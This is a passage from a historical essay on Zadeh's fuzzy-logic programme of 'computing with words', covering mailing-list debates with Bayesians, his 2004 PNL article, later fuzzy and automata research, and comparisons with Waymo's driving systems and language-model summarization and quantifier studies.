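Palmer also challenged the need for degrees of membership. Peter Tillers, a legal scholar on the list, had asked whether roller skates are motor vehicles, and Zadeh thought it was a matter of degree. Palmer pointed out that a judge must say yes or no, and that the skater's future depends on the decision. He therefore replaced the degree to which something is small with the probability that a person classifies it as small, given its size.

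This idea had come up on the list in February 2000, when Benjamin Grosof endorsed it and credited Laskey with an earlier statement. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, thought something along these lines could work but noted that it would not reproduce the fuzzy rules. Those rules calculate the degree of "A and B" from the degrees of A and B alone, whereas the probability also depends on how A and B are related. If 70% of people call a man tall and 30% call him not tall, the proportion who say both is presumably close to zero, not the 30% the fuzzy rule would give.

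Zadeh replied to Palmer by contrasting two people who know Robert. One knows him well and rates his honesty at about 0.9. The other is only an acquaintance and puts the probability that he is honest at about 0.9. Only the acquaintance is uncertain, and Zadeh held that theories of probability had no place for the close friend's kind of judgment. The example is a good one because the close friend is not predicting whether someone will call Robert honest. Palmer could answer that the rating matters only through the decisions people make with it, such as whether to lend Robert money, but that would not address what the friend means by it.

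Zadeh was less convincing when he claimed that probability theory cannot count the tall men in a room because it has no way to count the members of a fuzzy set. On Palmer's reading, each man has some probability of being called tall, and the expected number of men called tall is the sum of those probabilities, which is the same sum as the sigma count.

### Robert's health and Robert's shoes

In *A New Direction in AI*, Zadeh had inferred from "most young men are healthy" and "Robert is young" that "it is likely that Robert is healthy". In June 2003 he gave the list a problem of the same form, asking for the probability that Robert wears large shoes, given that most tall men wear large shoes and Robert is tall. He answered that the probability is indeterminate and that the premises "convey no information" about it, which undercut his own earlier example.

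Zadeh argued that the question has no meaning because Robert is a particular man, not a random draw. Even if Robert stands for a man picked at random, we don't know how he was picked, so the probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Zadeh applied this even to exact figures. If over 99% of professors have a doctorate and Robert is a professor, we can conclude that he has one with a probability over 0.99 only if every professor had an equal chance of being picked. With equal chances, and with sigma counts for the fuzzy sets, the probability in the shoe problem is "most".

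The 2001 inference therefore depends on an assumption that is not in its two premises. Bayesians also need an assumption, but they can justify it differently. If we know only that Robert is tall, we have no reason to expect his feet to differ from those of other tall men, however he came to our attention. Zadeh would not accept such a general principle, and he used the shoe problem to question much probabilistic reasoning in law. By that standard, his own conclusion about Robert's health is also unjustified.

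### The 2004 sequel

Zadeh returned to AI Magazine in Fall 2004 with *Precisiated Natural Language (PNL)*. The article added protoforms, the patterns that remain when we replace the particular words of a sentence with symbols. "Most Swedes are tall" and "most students are young" both have the protoform "Q A's are B's", where Q is a quantifier. A program can store one inference rule for this pattern and apply it to any subject.

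One of the article's worked problems had also been on the January list: if most Swedes are tall, what is their average height? Zadeh treated this as an optimization problem. Let g(u) describe how the population is distributed over heights u, and let tall(u) be the degree to which height u is tall. The possibility that the average height is v is then

the greatest value of most(∫ g(u) tall(u) du) over all g for which ∫ u g(u) du = v.

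The first integral is the proportion of Swedes who are tall, and the second is their average height. Suppose heights run from 150 to 200 cm, "tall" rises in a straight line from degree 0 at 170 cm to 1 at 180 cm, and "most" has the same curve as before. A population with three quarters of its members at 180 cm and the rest at 150 cm averages 172.5 cm. Three quarters of it is tall, so this average has possibility 1. An average of 168.75 cm has possibility 0.5, and 165 cm has possibility 0. The result, in words, is that the average height is at least about 172 cm.

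That bound depends on an implausible population in which a quarter of Swedes are exactly 150 cm tall, which the method must consider because no sentence rules it out. Palmer solved this by taking the distribution with maximum entropy, the one that spreads people over the available heights as evenly as the known facts allow. If 75% of Swedes count as tall, it gives an average of about 182 cm with the same limits. This single number is no more trustworthy as an estimate than the bound, since it comes largely from letting heights spread evenly up to 2 metres. Adding ordinary knowledge about how human heights vary would give a better estimate, and both methods could use it.

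In the sequel, Zadeh wrote that PNL works best with a small number of sentences and short chains of reasoning. Long chains are a problem because his rule for chained quantifiers weakens the conclusion with each link. If "most" guarantees three quarters at each link, a chain of three links guarantees only 42%, which is no longer a majority. He did not intend PNL for summarization, although summarizing stories had been the 2001 article's leading example of what AI could not do without a theory of perceptions. He had ruled out causality in 2001, but in 2004 he listed it among the concepts that PNL might define.

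## Later use of the theory, and AI's progress on the tasks Zadeh named

Zadeh repeated his diagnosis in *Toward Human Level Machine Intelligence* (2008), arguing that AI would have to adopt computing with words to reach human-level intelligence. By then other researchers had taken up his ideas, mostly under that older name. They tended to use only one part of the 2001 procedure.

### The perceptual computer

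In *An Architecture for Making Judgments Using Computing with Words* (2002), Jerry Mendel, an engineer at the University of Southern California, argued that an ordinary membership function doesn't capture how differently people understand a word. Once a designer has drawn a curve for "some", the curve is exact and doesn't show that disagreement. Mendel therefore represented each word by a type-2 fuzzy set, which can give a value a range of degrees of membership instead of a single one.

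Mendel proposed to get the ranges from surveys. In an earlier study he had given students 16 phrases, from "none" and "a little bit" to "a maximum amount", and asked where each one begins and ends on a scale from 0 to 10. The 70 usable replies gave an average position for each end point and a measure of how much people disagreed about it. Once he allowed for the disagreement, five of the phrases overlapped enough to cover the whole scale. A small vocabulary keeps these systems manageable because it limits the number of rules. With three conditions per rule, six words for each condition produce 216 rules, while three words produce only 27.

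Mendel called his design the perceptual computer. One of his examples is judging how flirtatious someone's behaviour is from signs such as eye contact and touching. The user describes each sign in words, and an encoder replaces the words with their type-2 fuzzy sets. Fuzzy rules then combine the sets, and the program reduces the result first to an interval and then to the interval's midpoint. If the interval is 3 to 5, for instance, the midpoint is 4, and a decoder shows the user only the word that fits 4 best.

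A survey is a better source for the numbers than a designer's intuition, but Mendel left many questions open. He did not know whether "some touching" covers the same stretch of the scale as "some" does on its own, how much of the disagreement to build into each set, or which operation should stand for "and". He also advised against rules with more than two conditions, because people find it very hard to relate more than two things at a time. Rules this simple suit a system that helps someone form a judgment, but they would not be enough to drive a car across a busy junction.

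### Machines that read words

Automata are abstract machines that move from state to state as they read symbols. Mingsheng Ying, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, proposed one that reads words instead. He started with a machine that accepts exact values and used Zadeh's extension principle to make it accept any fuzzy set of those values.

In 2006 Cao, Ying and Chen took the reverse approach in *Retraction and Generalized Extension of Computing with Words*, starting with a few words. Their example is a gas cooker whose temperature can be low, medium or high. The inputs are "small", "medium" and "large" flows of gas, each a fuzzy set over five settings. An expert states how possible each change of temperature is after each input. A sequence of changes is only as possible as its least possible step, and an end temperature has the possibility of the most possible sequence leading to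 it. If the cooker starts at low and receives a small, then a large, then a medium flow, it ends at medium temperature with possibility 0.7.

The machine can then handle inputs that the expert never mentioned. Setting 2 is "small" to degree 0.5 and "medium" to degree 0.2, so the calculation uses the expert's entries for both words, limited by those degrees. The machine handles new words in a similar way. This method requires many extra computations.

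*Probabilistic automata for computing with words*, by Cao, Xia and Ying, uses much the same construction with probabilities. Here a "word" can be a probability distribution, such as a 0.7 probability that a firm invests in project A and a 0.3 probability that it invests in project B. An expert says how likely the firm is to stay in a good situation after that choice, and the model calculates how likely it is when the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25 instead. Zadeh had told the Bayesians that probability theory needed extending before it could compute with words. Cao, Xia and Ying considered the fuzzy and probabilistic models complementary, and their mathematics gives no reason to prefer either.

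This work contributes more to the theory of computation than to the problem Zadeh posed in 2001. It uses his idea that words label perceptions, along with his fuzzy sets and extension principle, but someone still has to specify what the words mean and how the cooker behaves. Cao and colleagues wrote that experts choose both from experience or intuition.

### Learning the words from pictures

In *Using Soft Constraints To Learn Semantic Models Of Descriptions Of Shapes* (2010), Guadarrama and Pancho came much closer to the 2001 programme, because they translated descriptions into generalized constraints and had a program learn what the constraints meant. On a website, 40 users from 15 countries described coloured shapes so that other people could pick them out. The description "the blue square" became two constraints, one on colour and one on shape. The program cut each picture into shapes,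 measured 20 features of each shape and learned which features went with which words.

The program could then write descriptions of its own. In one picture, a shape was "red" to degree 0.68 and "rectangle" to degree 0.74, so "the red rectangle" fitted it to degree 0.68, the smaller of the two. The phrase fitted no other shape in the picture above 0.11, so it was safe to use. In another picture, "the green circle" fitted the intended shape to degree 0.57 but another shape to degree 0.53. The program tried longer patterns until it reached "the green circle in the front", which still fitted the intended shape to degree 0.57 and fitted no other shape above 0.07.

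People who read the program's descriptions chose the right shape 72% of the time. The human descriptions in the study were correct 75% of the time, so the program was nearly as accurate as the people it learned from. It had a vocabulary of only 30 words, though, and never learned the difference between "in" and "behind". It always wrote "in", the most frequent word of its class.

Deb Roy's earlier program, DESCRIBER, had learned a similar task with statistical models called Gaussian mixtures, and 81.3% of its descriptions were correct. It learned from only one person, a consistent native speaker who scored 89%, and its scenes were simpler, so comparing the two programs' scores doesn't show which mathematics is better. Both programs learned how to use words from images. Zadeh's notation gave Guadarrama and Pancho a convenient way to write down what their program had learned, and his rule for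 "and" helped it check for ambiguity.

Bernadette Bouchon-Meunier described a medical use of the same idea in a 2012 panel report in Mathware & Soft Computing, a magazine for fuzzy-systems researchers. Radiologists describe spots on a mammogram as "round" or "elongated", and machine learning can derive the membership functions for these words from measurements of the spots.

*Examples of Artificial Perceptions in Optical Character Recognition and Iris Recognition* sets Zadeh's theory aside. The paper doubts that his sentence about the price of oil expresses a perception at all, and treats it as a piece of economic theory whose meaning changes considerably depending on whether a six-year-old or a BP spokesman says it. It also reverses his claim that perceptions are fuzzy. It argues that a person looking at a letter simply sees an A or doesn't, while the paper's trained program had only an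 imprecise numerical estimate of the difference. The program put the gap between the A's and all other characters at 216 units, when the real distance was about 730.

The point about the oil price is good, because a listener who translates only the words loses whatever the speaker's identity adds. The argument from letters is weaker, because giving a yes-or-no answer when the task is to name a letter doesn't show that what people see is all or nothing, and a badly written A can make anyone hesitate.

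### Verdicts on computing with words

*What Computing with Words Means to Me* (Mendel, Zadeh and colleagues, 2010) opened by conceding that the phrase "means different things to different people". Seven researchers from a task force on the subject each explained what it meant to them. The term still had no agreed meaning 14 years after Zadeh's first paper on computing with words. The article had 233 citations in Scopus by July 2026.

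Two years later several of the theory's supporters were openly disappointed. Didier Dubois, a leading fuzzy-set theorist, told Mathware & Soft Computing that the impact of fuzzy logic in AI "is real but remains limited". AI conferences and journals regularly accepted such work, he said, but the logicians and Bayesians who dominated the field largely ignored it. In the panel report Janusz Kacprzyk, who used Zadeh's methods to summarize data in words, regretted that so few people outside the community had accepted them. He thought the methods could express how usual or how probable something is, but not yet a person's ability or willingness to act. He also thought it would be a long time before words entered the numerical models that most of science relies on.

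In 2012, Kreinovich judged that the field was still far from Zadeh's vision. He was troubled that every attempt to solve one of its problems made the methods more complex, and he asked, "Maybe it is time to rethink the whole approach?" He wanted a computer that could add "small" to "medium" directly, but nobody knew what the answer should be.

Emanuel Diamant, an Israeli engineer who had worked on security systems that process images, had a different explanation. In *When You Talk About "Information Processing"*, Diamant (2013) wrote that computing with words was "not taking off yet" because its founders had never asked what information is. He distinguished physical information, such as the clusters of similar pixels in an image, from semantic information, the meaning that people give those clusters by convention. In his view, a word gets its meaning from its place in a phrase, and the phrase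 from its place in a story. He thought Zadeh's followers went wrong by working with single words or small groups of them.

Diamant (2016), in *Computational Intelligence*, went further and called the phrase "computing with words" a contradiction in terms. He argued that computers at the time processed only data, and that a system cannot learn semantic information but must receive it from outside. He accepted Zadeh's idea that words would one day activate computers, but said he didn't "know yet how it could be done."

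Diamant was wrong about the machines. Language models run on ordinary computers and learn from large collections of text to predict the next word, and people now operate them by writing sentences. He was right, however, that the unit of meaning is the passage, not the word. A language model interprets "young" differently beside "judge" than beside "gymnast" because it also processes the surrounding text.

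### City driving

Kreinovich gave an example of how Zadeh's approach would begin to automate driving. A driver might say, "If a fast car in front is close and starts to brake, I brake hard," rather than specify pressing the pedal for 0.4 seconds with a force of 3.6 newtons when a car 20 feet ahead starts to brake. A fuzzy system would collect such rules and assign membership functions to "fast", "close" and "hard".

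Waymo's driverless cars work from measurements instead. According to the company's 2024 announcement *Meet the 6th-generation Waymo Driver*, the system has 13 cameras, 6 radars and 4 lidars, which measure distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Learned models find other road users in this data and predict where they will go. *MotionLM* (Seff, Cera, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes one way to make these predictions, developed at Waymo. The model divides movement into small steps from a fixed list and predicts them one at a time for several road users together, much as a language model predicts words.

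The steps in *MotionLM* are granules, in Zadeh's terms, but they have sharp boundaries, which he considered a weakness of other methods. The sharp boundaries do little harm here because the model assigns probabilities to many possible sequences of steps, so it can still represent uncertainty about whether a cyclist will turn.

Zadeh's prediction that numerical computing could not handle city traffic has proved wrong. Fortune reported in November 2026, in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that Waymo's robotaxis were giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Waymo found that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

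Waymo's cars have had more trouble on freeways. On 11 November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which reported no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. A defender of Zadeh might argue that a driver has to understand why the patrol cars are there and that knowing their exact distance doesn't help with this, but it is hard to see how a membership function would help either.

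### Stories, and words such as "most"

Summarizing a story was Zadeh's other leading test. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang, Karpinska and colleagues (2024) had people who had read the books check 3,158 claims from summaries of 26 novels written by language models. They chose novels from 2023 and 2024 because these were unlikely to be in the models' training data. About 90% of the claims by the best model, Claude 3 Opus, were faithful to the book. Most of the errors concerned events or the condition of characters, and the summaries overemphasized the ends of books. So the program Zadeh said nobody could write existed, with faults, by early 2024. The models of late 2026 are several generations newer.

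Some of the faults involve the kind of language that interested Zadeh. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Summaries by three of the models contained broader conclusions than the research supported in 26% to 73% of cases, even when the instructions asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by people. A summary that turns "most of the patients in this trial improved" into "the drug works" loses the quantifier "most", which Zadeh's method was designed to preserve.

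Language models may still be able to interpret such words. *Pragmatic Reasoning Unlocks Quantifier Semantics for Foundation Models* (Li, Menon, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could recover the percentages behind words like "few" and "most". The method first uses a trained model to score how strongly a sentence with a percentage supports the same sentence with a quantifier. It then accounts for what else the speaker might have said. If 98% of the apples were red, a speaker would probably have chosen "almost all", so "most" suggests a lower figure. The second step improved the predictions by 20% over a literal reading, with no extra training.

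The model's score for how well "most" fits 70% serves as a degree of membership. It also resembles what Jason Palmer proposed on the UAI list, since it is a probability that the word applies. The model learned the word's usage from text, so nobody had to draw the membership curve by hand.

*Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly, Steyvers and colleagues, 2024) gave ten language models statements in which a speaker called something "probable" or "highly unlikely" and asked what probability the speaker had in mind. Seven of the ten gave figures similar to people's. But whether the statement was true affected the models' answers much more than people's, because the models mixed what they had learned about the world into their estimates of what the speaker believed. Zadeh's translation avoids this mistake because it uses only the sentence it is given.

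### How Laskey's bet turned out

Supporters of fuzzy logic can claim some of this progress. Nearly everything inside a neural network is a matter of degree. Language models, for example, weight the earlier words by numbers between 0 and 1 to predict the next word. People give these systems vague instructions in ordinary language and get useful answers, which is what Zadeh wanted from computing with words.

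But Zadeh argued more specifically that AI needed explicit constraints because methods based on probability could not handle perceptions. Language models contain no such constraints, and their training consists largely of adjusting the probabilities they assign to words. They also convert words to numbers and back to words, which Kreinovich wanted to avoid. If any system that accepts English and uses graded values counts as computing with words, the term no longer describes a method that AI lacked in 2001.

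In 2001, Kathryn Laskey expected progress to come from learning how to turn raw sensory data into a verbal summary, and she considered reasoning directly from sentences a dead end. Work on self-driving cars supports her emphasis on sensory data, since the difficult part was turning camera images and laser echoes into a usable account of the road. But that account doesn't have to be verbal, since a car can brake for a pedestrian without forming a sentence about it. The engineers also relied mainly on large amounts of data and ordinary chips, not on the study of animals or the quantum model she had in mind.

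Language models fit Laskey's prediction less well. They acquired most of their ability from text, without sight or hearing, and they reason from sentences better than either side of the 2001 argument had reason to expect. She was right that such reasoning would not come from operations such as taking the smaller of two degrees, but sentences turned out to be a much richer starting point than she thought.
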